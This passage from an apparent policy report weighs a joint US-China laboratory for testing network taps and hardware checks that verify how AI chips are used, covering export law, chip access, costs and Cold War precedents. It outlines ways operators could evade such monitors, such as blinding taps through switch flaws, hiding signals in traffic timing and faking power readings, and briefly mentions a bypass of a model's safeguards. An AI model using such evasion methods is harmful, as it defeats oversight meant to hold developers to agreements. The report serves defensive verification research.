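How much the engineers learn about the chips depends on where they put the tap. Servers in an AI cluster often exchange data over public standards such as Ethernet, so engineers can design a tap for those links from published documents. The faster links between chips in the same rack often use the manufacturer's own protocol. To tap these, the engineers would have to learn how the chips signal to each other and handle errors, which a manufacturer may regard as trade secrets.

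The traffic also reveals facts about the model, even if encryption hides its contents. In the simplest way to train on many chips, every chip holds a full copy of the model, and after each step the chips average the corrections they have calculated. With a common averaging method called ring all-reduce, each of *N* chips sends

2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × (size of the corrections)

in every step. Suppose an observer knows that the cluster has 64 chips and stores each correction in two bytes, and the tap counts 27.6 gigabytes leaving one chip per step. The corrections must then take up about 14 gigabytes, so the model has about 7 billion parameters. Frontier developers divide their models among chips in more complicated ways, which makes the calculation harder, but the traffic then carries traces of their method, and that is valuable too. In one common arrangement, each chip stores a slice of the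 model and fetches the other slices over the network when it needs them. A full, unencrypted recording of that cluster's traffic would contain the model itself.

An engineer who installs taps in a working data centre would learn where the cables run, who can open which cabinet and how the staff update software. Attack tests would reveal more, because a team that blinds the tap through a flaw in a network switch has found a possible way into every data centre that uses the same switch, perhaps including some in its own country.

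Bucknall and colleagues' judgement therefore holds up well for the specification and the analysis software, which the two sides can develop without opening a secret machine. It holds up less well for a tap on the links inside a rack. They mention proposals for verification hardware that works independently of the chip's specification, which would reduce the exposure, but a tap that has to interpret a private protocol can't be fully independent of that specification. Attack tests on equipment that both countries use are probably as risky as the joint evaluations the paper ranks as harder.

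### Controls and what they cost

The simplest control is to keep real secrets out of the building. The host can run stand-in workloads, meaning public models trained with public code, so that a leaked recording harms nobody. The drawback is that the taps will be calibrated on unrepresentative traffic. Suppose 1,000 taps each check their traffic once an hour and raise a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, which is about 2.4 false alarms a day in total. If a company's private training methods differ enough from the stand-ins to raise that rate tenfold, there will be 24 a day, and the inspected side will have to explain each one by revealing something about its work.

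Using older chips reduces the risk in a similar way, because their design is less valuable and more people already understand it. But newer chips may use faster links, and a tap that keeps up with the old links may lose data on the new ones. Researchers can correct for this only if someone tells them how the new links differ, which is part of what the host is trying to protect.

Separate rooms and networks protect secrets that have to be on site. Engineers leave their phones outside, the test network has no connection to the internet, and guards from both sides check every disk that leaves. These precautions slow the work. A programmer who needs a software library has to request it and wait for both sides to scan it, and nobody can use a coding assistant that runs in an outside data centre. Separation also discourages the casual conversations in which engineers discover they have misunderstood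 each other.

With tiered access, a few people from each side see the full recordings and everyone else sees summaries. This makes leaks less likely and easier to trace. However, the field has so few specialists that the people with full access become a bottleneck, and everyone else has to accept conclusions they cannot check. The two sides also need equal numbers of people with full access, or one side will be relying on the other's word.

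Joint review before publication lets each side remove its secrets from a paper. To keep either side from using the review to block embarrassing results, the rules could let reviewers remove technical details but not findings. The host could then publish, for example, that the tap missed three of ten attacks without explaining how those attacks evaded it.

Each side may also want to keep its attack methods secret, even from the other team, but it can still prove that an attack worked. Before the test, the attackers write down which forbidden computation they will run and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, which commits them to the text without revealing it. They run the computation and, if the tap detects nothing unusual, disclose the document. The other side can confirm from the fingerprint that nobody changed the document, and from the cluster's output that the computation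 took place. It knows that the tap failed but not why, so its engineers can't repair the fault. A time limit on secrecy would help, but a government may be reluctant to give up a method that still works on other targets.

### American law on who may enter

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A laboratory can make such a "deemed export" through a conversation, or by letting a visitor inspect equipment if that reveals how it works. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum.

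Moving the laboratory abroad does not remove the problem, because similar rules apply when someone in a third country releases American technology to a Chinese engineer. Legal immunities might protect an international centre but would not protect the American company that supplied the technology.

The regulations distinguish between using a machine and learning how it works. A Chinese engineer who runs a program on an American chip normally receives no controlled technology. If the same engineer reads unpublished documents about the chip's links, the host may need a licence, depending on how Commerce classifies the documents. Some controls on shipping an item do not apply to people who learn about it inside the United States. A host would need legal advice on each component, and would need new advice as the lists change. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the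 chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers associated software and technology. The same rule removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models.

Universities mainly avoid these licences through the exclusion for fundamental research. It applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided that they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is outside the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology brought into the research. If a joint team invents a tap and intends to publish the design, the design could qualify, but the confidential chip manual the team used could not.

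The exclusion conflicts with several of the controls above. If the team agrees that either government may stop publication on security grounds, the results it withholds lose the exclusion until the restriction ends, and showing them to a foreign colleague may require a licence. The research still qualifies if a company that lent the host a manual checks a draft to make sure it doesn't disclose the manual's contents. A host could get round the conflict by running an open project and a closed one, with a licence for the closed one. The US government can grant that licence if it wants the research to happen, so the law is a much greater obstacle to a university acting on its own than to a project that both governments have approved.

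The U.S.-China science agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979, offers little help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it lapsed on 27 August 2024, and on 13 December the two governments signed a protocol extending it for five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) dates the new term from 27 August, so it would end in August 2029.

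The renewed agreement is much narrower than the old one. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* explains that the earlier text explicitly applied to universities and students as well as governments, while the new one applies only to work between governments. According to the State Department, as reported in the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*, the new agreement covers only basic research and does not facilitate the development of critical technologies, including AI. China IPR (2025), a specialist legal blog, adds that American officials must clear technological collaboration in advance. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) named public health, environmental science and disaster prevention among the fields still covered.

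A tap project would almost certainly fall outside the agreement, so its engineers would lose the new text's assurance that neither government should arbitrarily detain participants or ban them from leaving the country in connection with joint activities. An American who knows how to defeat a tap might want that assurance before flying to Beijing, as might a Chinese engineer before flying to the United States. To protect them, the two governments would have to write similar terms into a separate agreement.

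### An order by nationality

On 12 June 2026 Commerce showed how quickly it can change who has access. It sent the American AI company Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called this the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, gave no specific details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) noted that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer rather than try to separate its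 users by nationality.

The government was concerned about a way around the safeguards on Fable, a version of Mythos for general use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the partner that reported it. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Commerce eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on security standards.

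It is doubtful that the regulations supported the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that Commerce has held that potential access is not a release. Users receive a model's answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves. Even if this argument is right, it would have been little help to a laboratory on the evening of 12 June, which had to comply at once or risk breaking the law.

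The order concerned commercial products and lasted 18 days, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a laboratory it had approved. But a similar order against a joint laboratory would do more damage than an interruption to a commercial service. It would shut out the Chinese engineers and, if it made no exception for allies, as the original did not, it would also shut out a Swiss director or a British referee. The Americans could carry on alone, but the Chinese side would have no reason to trust work done in its absence. A host in the United States would need a written rule that whenever either side loses access, all work stops and both sides lock the equipment away. The host would also be wise to obtain a licence naming the project and its staff before anyone moves in. American weapons laboratories have their own, stricter restrictions on Chinese visitors.

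### Chinese law on what may leave

Chinese law can also treat a conversation as an export. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items, including technical data, to a foreign organisation or person, even if nothing crosses a border. A Chinese engineer might therefore need permission to explain a controlled component to an American colleague in the same laboratory.

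Under China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, state secrets can include matters of science and technology. The latest revision, which took effect in May 2024, added duties to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still cause harm if disclosed. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave those jobs. The engineers who know most about protecting Chinese data centres may therefore find it hard to travel. Those who do travel may avoid a subject because they are unsure whether it is secret, and their American colleagues may mistake this caution for concealment.

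Recordings from a tap would also come under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It gives special protection to "important data", which organisations generally can't send abroad without passing a government security assessment. Rules from March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no important data or personal information. This exemption might cover traffic from a public model but not from a large Chinese company's cluster, and the host would need an official answer before making the recording. According to CSIS, working with data in China has become harder since the law took effect. The simplest solution may be to analyse Chinese recordings on a trusted cluster in China and American ones in the United States, so only the agreed answers cross the border, but this means building and guarding two clusters.

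China IPR cites regulations from 1986 that require Chinese scholars abroad, in certain circumstances, to disclose potentially patentable inventions to the Chinese embassy. A host that promised its American partners complete confidentiality might be making a promise its Chinese staff could not legally keep. It would do better to agree on a list of what each side may report home, and to whom.

### Would a safe laboratory learn anything?

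A critic could accept all these controls and still conclude that research in a laboratory safe enough for both sides would reveal too little to justify building it. The engineers would test taps on old chips running public models, and each side would keep its best attacks secret, so neither government should trust a finding that the taps were secure.

Such an announcement would be worth little, but failures are more useful in early research, and those on public equipment are informative. Researchers can study how to detect undeclared work with a public model, published code and ordinary network links. If attackers can hide a forbidden computation there, where the analysts know every detail of the declared work, they can probably hide one in a secret cluster, where the analysts know much less. Researchers can drop a design that fails the public test before anyone risks a secret on it.

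Public designs also avoid much of the legal trouble, because published technology is generally outside the American export regulations. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find backdoors. They also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

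The public stage cannot cover all the testing needed before both sides accept a tap. Britain and Norway also began with a harmless substitute, but they had to test their instrument on real plutonium to find out how well it worked. Each side could first try the public tap design on its own secret cluster and report only whether it kept up with the traffic and how many false alarms it raised. Neither could check the other's report, and an inspected side that wanted a weak tap would have reason to leave out the tap's failures. The final tests would therefore still have to take place on current hardware, with engineers from both countries present and licences from both governments.

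## Getting AI chips and the cooperation of their makers

The final tests of a network tap need current AI hardware, and paying for access isn't enough. Engineers may also need permission to break the machines, the manufacturer's confidential documents, or its agreement to change the chip.

### How much access each task needs

Renting chips by the hour is enough for writing analysis software, but cloud companies don't let customers attach devices to rented machines. The other tasks need more access than renting provides, and the table lists them by how hard that access is to get, easiest first.

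| Access | What researchers can do with it | Tasks that need it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware anyone can buy | Run any program and attach instruments from outside | Power meters; taps where cables leave the building; taps on optical fibre | The seller, and any government that licenses the sale |
| Hardware one may destroy | Open cases, cut into chips, attack seals | Tamper-proof enclosures; scans for hidden circuits; physical theft of a chip's secret keys | The owner or donor |
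| Firmware and interface documents | Read private protocols and alter the programs built into a server | Taps on copper links inside a rack; checks on how a server starts up | The maker of the chip or component, by contract |
| Changes to the chip design | Add new functions to the silicon | Switches that copy their own traffic; stronger on-chip security | The chip maker |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for secure devices that sit beside AI chips, similarly distinguishes between built-in hardware, retrofitted hardware, firmware and software.

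Power sensors need the least access, because a meter goes on the cable that feeds a rack and doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation. Training usually draws more power than running a finished model and produces large synchronised peaks. According to IFP, early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything. Detecting an operator who makes training look like ordinary use or tampers with the meter is still an open problem. Researchers can study both on machines they have bought.

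The access needed for a network tap depends on which cable is tapped. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that the easiest place is where the data centre connects to the outside world. A typical group of 256 Nvidia H100 chips answering users' prompts produces about 385,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even if a data centre with 200,000 chips sent out 100 times as much traffic as this rate implies, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The German stock exchange already uses similar devices to record trading traffic.

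A cheater might still hide messages in the timing or headers of permitted traffic. Cankaya calls the capacity of these hidden channels the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough alone. Taps inside the data centre would provide a second safeguard. A passive splitter can divert part of the light in an optical fibre to a tap without altering the rest. Such splitters are on sale, but it is unclear whether enough light would remain on every link. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, or $19 million to $140 million for one as expensive as Colossus 1.

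Copper cables, which connect the chips inside many racks, are much harder to tap. A tap can't split an electrical signal this fast, so it has to decode the signal and send it on. Either the switch maker would have to modify its chip to copy traffic to an extra output, or the maker of retimers, which clean up and repeat the signal, would have to add such an output. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. The problem is also growing, since Nvidia's copper-connected racks hold 72 chips today and the company plans systems with 576. The tap project could begin at the edge of the data centre without anyone's help, but would need a supplier's cooperation to monitor traffic inside a rack.

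New on-chip features need the most cooperation, although weaker versions are already on sale. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, runs programs in an encrypted environment and lets a chip prove what it has loaded. A researcher who buys the chip can attack this feature, but only Nvidia can improve it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that users of such features must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. The features also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and don't yet suit the largest models.

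### Whether both sides need to trust the same chip

Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, which is a reason to seek the makers' help despite the difficulty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, instead recommends that the field give very low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. It mainly argues that rivals won't trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Researchers have also built hidden flaws into chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

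In the draft's design, each side uses processors that it alone trusts, and both sides have to trust only simple optical parts. The inspecting side supplies the processor for the tap, which turns each stretch of traffic into a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) and sends only the hashes out of the building. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the inspected side a copy of every bit. The inspected side has the original traffic or can reproduce it, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the fibre carried nothing else. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random, and the inspected side has to produce the matching data for analysis in a secure environment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a version of this design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that random sampling keeps the overhead low.

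The argument is strong on leaks. A hidden circuit in the tap would be of little use to a spy if the inspected side could check everything the tap sent, so the tap project would need to dismantle fewer processors. The argument is weaker on tampering, because the tap is in the inspected side's building and the draft relies on cameras, sensors or guards to protect it. The inspected side would also have to store or exactly reproduce the traffic. Cankaya thinks it could store the traffic leaving the building, but not the far larger volume between chips, which the taps would have to sample sparsely. Both states could reasonably start with this design, since it needs no redesigned chips, and leave the on-chip work for later.

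### Prototypes built outside the chip makers

Two small companies have begun this kind of work on Nvidia hardware. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation, or re-running part of the declared work to see whether the results match. The hardware engineering firm also works on power analysis and on erasing a cluster's memory to show that no undeclared program or data remains in it.

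Amodo Design ran the first experiments for *Memory Wipes* on H200s too. The firm estimated that a full wipe of a newer GB200 machine would take about 24 hours because its disks write slowly, or about 43 minutes if it skipped the disks. A day-long pause would make frequent wipes very expensive. Somebody with a GB200 needs to check these estimates, since the experiments used a different machine.

The other company, Lucid Computing, plans to have independent attackers test verification devices. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers of eight H100 chips each. Lucid will fit the servers with devices that check where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. The institute's attackers will write their own test plan, which Lucid won't review in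 advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. The attackers will try to fake power readings, route traffic around the monitors and tamper with the hardware. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%.

Lucid's devices record summary facts about network traffic and never copy the full traffic, so this test is narrower than the one the tap project would need. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000, and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, but Lucid describes the project as only starting and reports no results.

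Both companies are describing their own work and looking for support, but their accounts show that a small team can start without a chip maker's permission. Lucid also cites an Amodo review that found the basic algorithms well advanced but nearly everything needed to deploy them behind schedule, including ways to assure the installation of taps. According to the review, nobody had seriously begun to attack recomputation systems.

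### The AI Verification Consortium

IFP wants to give such teams better hardware. Under its 2026 proposal, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, would lead an AI Verification Consortium together with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about AI work it wants to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and tell diplomats what is possible. IFP considered a purely philanthropic version but thought government leadership might be necessary to get rival AI companies to work closely together.

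The consortium would first set up shared testbeds. AI companies and cloud providers would donate machines, and the consortium would agree on the specifications with its partners. Researchers from industry, government and non-profit groups could then tamper with the equipment and even break it. Permission to break it matters most, because researchers can't properly test an enclosure on a server they must return intact.

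It would also offer prizes. The simpler ones need no donated hardware, since the sponsor states a problem and pays whoever solves it. One prize could be for identifying the type of work from power readings even when the operator tries to disguise it. Another could be for speeding up cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, which are still far too slow for frontier models. IFP points to the ZPrize competitions, which paid out over $4 million for faster cryptography of this type and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

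The larger prize competition is adversarial. Teams, which could be national AI institutes or companies, submit designs for verification systems. Judges review the designs on paper for weaknesses, then choose the finalists. Each finalist gets full control of a small cluster, for example one under 1 MW, and runs real AI work on it. The teams enter into mock agreements, such as one that permits running models but forbids training them. A team can freely install devices on its own cluster, but it can install them on another team's cluster only if both teams agree. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught and to teams that prove another team broke one.

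A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 MW could power very roughly 600 chips after allowing for cooling. That is enough to reproduce many network problems, but fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind. IFP also concedes that no contest will attract attacks as strong as those a major state would mount against a real agreement. A state might blackmail an employee, so the judges' review on paper also matters.

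Lastly, the consortium would coordinate a pilot data centre to test whether the separate devices work together on frontier workloads at an acceptable cost. US intelligence agencies would help test its security by attacking it. IFP expects several rounds of pilots. It wants the pilot site kept separate from any maximum-security data centre, because verification devices can open new ways in for spies and insiders.

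IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could reduce other governments' confidence in the technology, which is an obvious weakness in a model for joint research. Ideally, IFP would let other governments take part in the research or at least observe it, but it thinks speed matters more. Putting speed first may be right for inventing devices, but it is wrong for final acceptance, where the purpose is to gain a rival's confidence. The contest adapts better to two states because each team keeps control of its own cluster. An American and a Chinese team could each keep its cluster at home and negotiate which devices the other may install.

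### What the tap project would cost

According to IFP, a state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

The tap project needs the same equipment at two sites, one for each state, so that each team can repeat the other's measurements. It also needs spares to take apart. The budget below assumes $300,000 for a server and $3.5 million for a rack-scale system, both in line with IFP's prices. For the taps, it uses Cankaya's estimate that the necessary hardware exists for under $10,000 a unit.

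| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers, four at each site | 8 | $2.4 million |
| Servers to break, one at each site | 2 | $0.6 million |
| Servers for trusted clusters, two at each site | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Rack-scale systems, one at each site | 2 | $7.0 million |
| Rack-scale system to dismantle, shared | 1 | $3.5 million |
| Network taps | 40 | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | | **$15.1 million** |

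This buys only one manufacturer's chips. A second set from the other country would cost another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $28.6 million, assuming the same prices and no duplication of the taps or trusted clusters.

The taps are the cheapest item. Dismantling half of them to look for alterations would waste $200,000 of equipment, less than the price of one server. Custom prototypes could easily cost five times as much as catalogue parts, but even then the loss would be $1 million. The project should therefore cut spending on racks before taps.

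Staff would cost about as much as machines. Thirty engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $27 million over three years. Buildings, electricity and guards would be extra. If the tests involved valuable model weights, the site would also need far stronger protection. IFP quotes a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small data centre secure enough to hold them. A project as slow as AVNG would also have to pay for new chips before it finished.

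Even so, either government could afford the hardware. This budget would give each site only about 100 working chips if its rack held 72. To learn how a tap behaves among thousands of chips, the engineers would have to borrow time on a company's cluster, where they could not run tests that damage the equipment.

### What the companies gain and risk

Chip makers' clearest potential gain is sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how customers use exported chips, governments could relax broad bans and American companies could earn more abroad. IFP similarly argues that chips that can prove their location would be easier to export to allies. The industry also has experience designing for a government customer. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, the department and AMD have worked together for decades on new features for AMD's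 processors. But the department has far more bargaining power than a small verification laboratory would, because it buys some of the world's largest supercomputers.

In return, a chip maker would have to show outsiders how its private links work and accept that they may publish a flaw in its product. Foreign customers may also suspect that a chip able to report on its use could be switched off remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend that any mechanism that is also an enforcement tool require approval from several parties, which might reassure some customers.

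AMD has publicly supported open testbeds in a statement for ARIA's *Scaling Inference Lab*, a British project to test hardware for running AI models. This is evidence that a major chip maker sees value in shared facilities, but AMD did not promise to support verification or mention letting foreign engineers dismantle chips or read confidential manuals. A host that fails to persuade the large chip makers could approach a retimer supplier instead, which has fewer secrets at stake. The drawback is that current retimers delay the signal by about 60 billionths of a second on each pass, and faster links will probably add more delay.

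Cloud companies would gain a way to prove to customers and regulators what happens in their data centers. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking the security reports of individual components to tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered, so that outsiders can check the whole site. A bank or a foreign government might pay more for computing with such assurances. But the equipment puts revenue at risk. In Cankaya's example, a cluster that produces 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day. That income could stop if a tap that forwards all the cluster's traffic failed. Taps that only split light are safer, so a cloud company would probably accept those first.

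AI developers could use verification to compete on safety without asking customers to take their word for it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, give the example of a developer who proves that a model passed certain safety tests without exposing sensitive information. IFP adds that companies could hold one another to precautions that none wants to take alone, such as leaving dangerous virology data out of training. Several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have expressed support for managing the pace of development. Donating hardware is a bigger commitment than expressing support, because racks in a testbed no longer train models or serve customers. Companies also have to consider that a government may make a verification method compulsory once it works.

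These incentives make companies more likely to cooperate on devices they can remove and on tests that use their older machines. The incentives are much weaker for sharing confidential documents or changing designs, so a government would probably have to pay for that cooperation or make it a condition of a contract or an export licence.

### Access to Chinese chips

Chinese developers use American chips as well as Chinese ones. IFP notes that Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and that the White House believes the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on newer Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. A tap that works on Nvidia machines would therefore cover some of Chinese developers' computing. But American policy is reducing that share. The November rule on renting chips abroad pushes Chinese developers towards domestic hardware, and the further export controls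 that IFP recommends would do the same. If these controls succeed, researchers will be able to learn less about Chinese data centres from an American testbed.

Results don't transfer easily between designs, even among American companies. Nvidia's 72-chip racks use copper inside, so optical taps can capture only the traffic that leaves the rack. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in one pod, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside a pod, where taps between pods would miss it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, announced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend chips largely with optical fibre. Passive taps might work better there than on Nvidia's copper, but to find out, researchers would need to measure how much light the links can lose and still work.

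The analysis also changes with the chip. A power signature learned on Nvidia chips may not fit Huawei's Ascend chip doing the same job. Different chips also round numbers and order calculations differently, so a trusted Nvidia cluster might report a mismatch when it re-runs work from a Huawei cluster, even if that work was reported honestly. On-chip reports depend on keys that each manufacturer controls. The parts that depend least on the chip do carry over, such as the rules for custody, the hashing of standard network traffic and the methods for organising attacks.

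Equal treatment would mean the same four levels of access to Chinese accelerators. American export controls complicate buying them for an American team. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break those controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. The guidance made an allowance for people who obtain a chip only to analyse or destructively test it, which might cover a teardown but probably not a working cluster. A host would need current written permission for the whole project.

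The Chinese side would have to give permission to destroy the chips, and it has a particular reason to refuse. A teardown can reveal which factory made a component and with what equipment, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. Beijing might allow a teardown only for an older chip, or only in a Chinese laboratory with American engineers watching. The project would need Huawei itself to provide confidential documents and make design changes. Huawei has been on the US Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, since 2019, so American engineers would generally need a licence to send it controlled technical information. China's own export law applies to what Huawei tells them.

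US export controls also limit which American chips the Chinese site can use. The H200 is a sensible choice for the matched servers because the US has already approved its sale to China, but installing the newest rack-scale systems at the Chinese site would require an American licence. Without one, the Chinese team would have to accept results from a machine it could not examine in China.

The two governments could deal with both problems through an exchange. Each would supply the same number of its own servers to both sites, with spares and equal rights to dismantle them, and would license the other's engineers to use the documents they needed. They would probably begin with chips at least a generation behind the newest, so neither government should claim the tap works on its latest machines until both sets of engineers have repeated the tests on them.

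## National laboratories

If equal numbers of American and Chinese servers are to go to a site in each country, each government needs a site it already trusts with secrets, and a national laboratory is the obvious choice. In the United States, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia develop and maintain nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, which also owns laboratories that do mostly open science, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, specialises in measurement. A government will generally believe its own laboratory's report on a network tap, but the rival government won't, so a national laboratory makes sense as a host only if it can work with a counterpart on the other side.

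### What the American laboratories offer

Sandia, in New Mexico, has an annual budget of about $5 billion and engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In AFCEA's *Sandia Leans Into Artificial Intelligence*, Sandia's director, Laura McGill, described a foundry that makes radiation-resistant chips, a centre for detecting counterfeit microelectronics, and work with industry to check commercial chips for vulnerabilities. The tap project needs this kind of inspection after manufacturing. Sandia's staff also hold security clearances and work in guarded buildings, so a chip maker might lend them a confidential manual it would never lend to a university. The foundry is less useful, because China would be unlikely to accept a tap containing a chip from an American weapons laboratory unless its own engineers could take identical chips home and dissect them.

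The laboratories also have long experience of verification. For Project Vela, Los Alamos and Sandia built satellite detectors to spot nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, while other researchers studied how to recognise underground explosions from their seismic waves. The researchers needed no Soviet help, because they could watch from orbit, listen from abroad and set off explosions on American soil. One of these explosions was Long Shot, an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island in 1965. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula American seismologists had based on explosions in Nevada put Long Shot's yield at 300 kilotons. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size looks much bigger in Alaska. Vela could show that the formula needed a correction for each test site, but the best way to find the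 correction for a Soviet site was to record a Soviet explosion of known size.

A laboratory working alone on a tap would face the same limit. It could learn how the tap behaves on Nvidia machines but not on a Huawei cluster in China.

National measurement institutes, including NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology, measure the same object in turn and publish how far their results differ. They could test a tap in the same way, with each institute running an agreed workload past it. This method depends on everyone wanting the right answer, however, and weapons laboratories have more experience with people who want to deceive them.

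### The Cooperative Monitoring Center

Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center has worked on treaty monitoring and confidence-building between states since 1994, including with Russian scientists in its early years. In a Sandia report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) propose that the centre recruit participants, choose topics and lead the discussion "as a neutral third party" in AI talks with China. They count at least eight US-China dialogues on AI since 2022 that were either Track II (between non-officials) or Track 1.5 (with officials also taking part). Most participants had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military. Camp and Bachman want more engineers and company staff to take part, and they want the talks held at national laboratories.

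This role covers holding talks, not testing devices. It would still help the tap project, because the specification comes out of talks, and engineers can say which demands are feasible. The centre's claim to neutrality is harder to accept. It may be neutral between two foreign countries, but it belongs to a laboratory that builds weapons for the United States, which is a party here. Chinese participants would reasonably treat it as the American side's technical staff. It could do that job very well, and China would then need a similar team of its own.

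### Possible Chinese counterparts

The closest Chinese equivalent to the three American weapons laboratories is the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP). Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes it as responsible for nuclear weapons research and answerable to a department of the Chinese military. Its main site is in Mianyang, Sichuan. The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing does research for CAEP on both warhead design and arms control. Its arms-control specialists would understand the tap project's problems at once, but like Los Alamos, they have very little independence from their government. CAEP, like Huawei, is on the US Entity List.

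Visitors can find it difficult to learn what a Chinese scientist's institution really does. Hecker recounts how Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, met a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang at a Washington reception in January 1979. Agnew said his own interest was "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. Yang Fujia, the Fudan University physicist who later arranged Agnew's visits to China, also had ties to the weapons programme that few people even in China knew about.

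Civilian laboratories would be easier partners. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen operates large clusters of Huawei's Ascend chips, which the tap project needs, and Shanghai AI Laboratory does research on AI safety. Both have state backing, but neither has a publicly known mandate to work on treaty verification. Outsiders can't tell whether either could refuse a request from the military or publish a result that embarrassed Beijing. An American negotiator would want written answers about who appoints the director, who can see visitors' data and which staff also do military work, and China would be entitled to ask the same about Argonne.

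### The dispute behind the Joint Verification Experiment

The best precedent for laboratories from rival states testing verification equipment together is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. It arose from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but they disagreed about how to measure the yield of a test, and the treaty was still unratified in 1988.

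The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that it recorded outside the Soviet Union. Seismologists calculated the magnitude *M* of an explosion and converted it to a yield *q*, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

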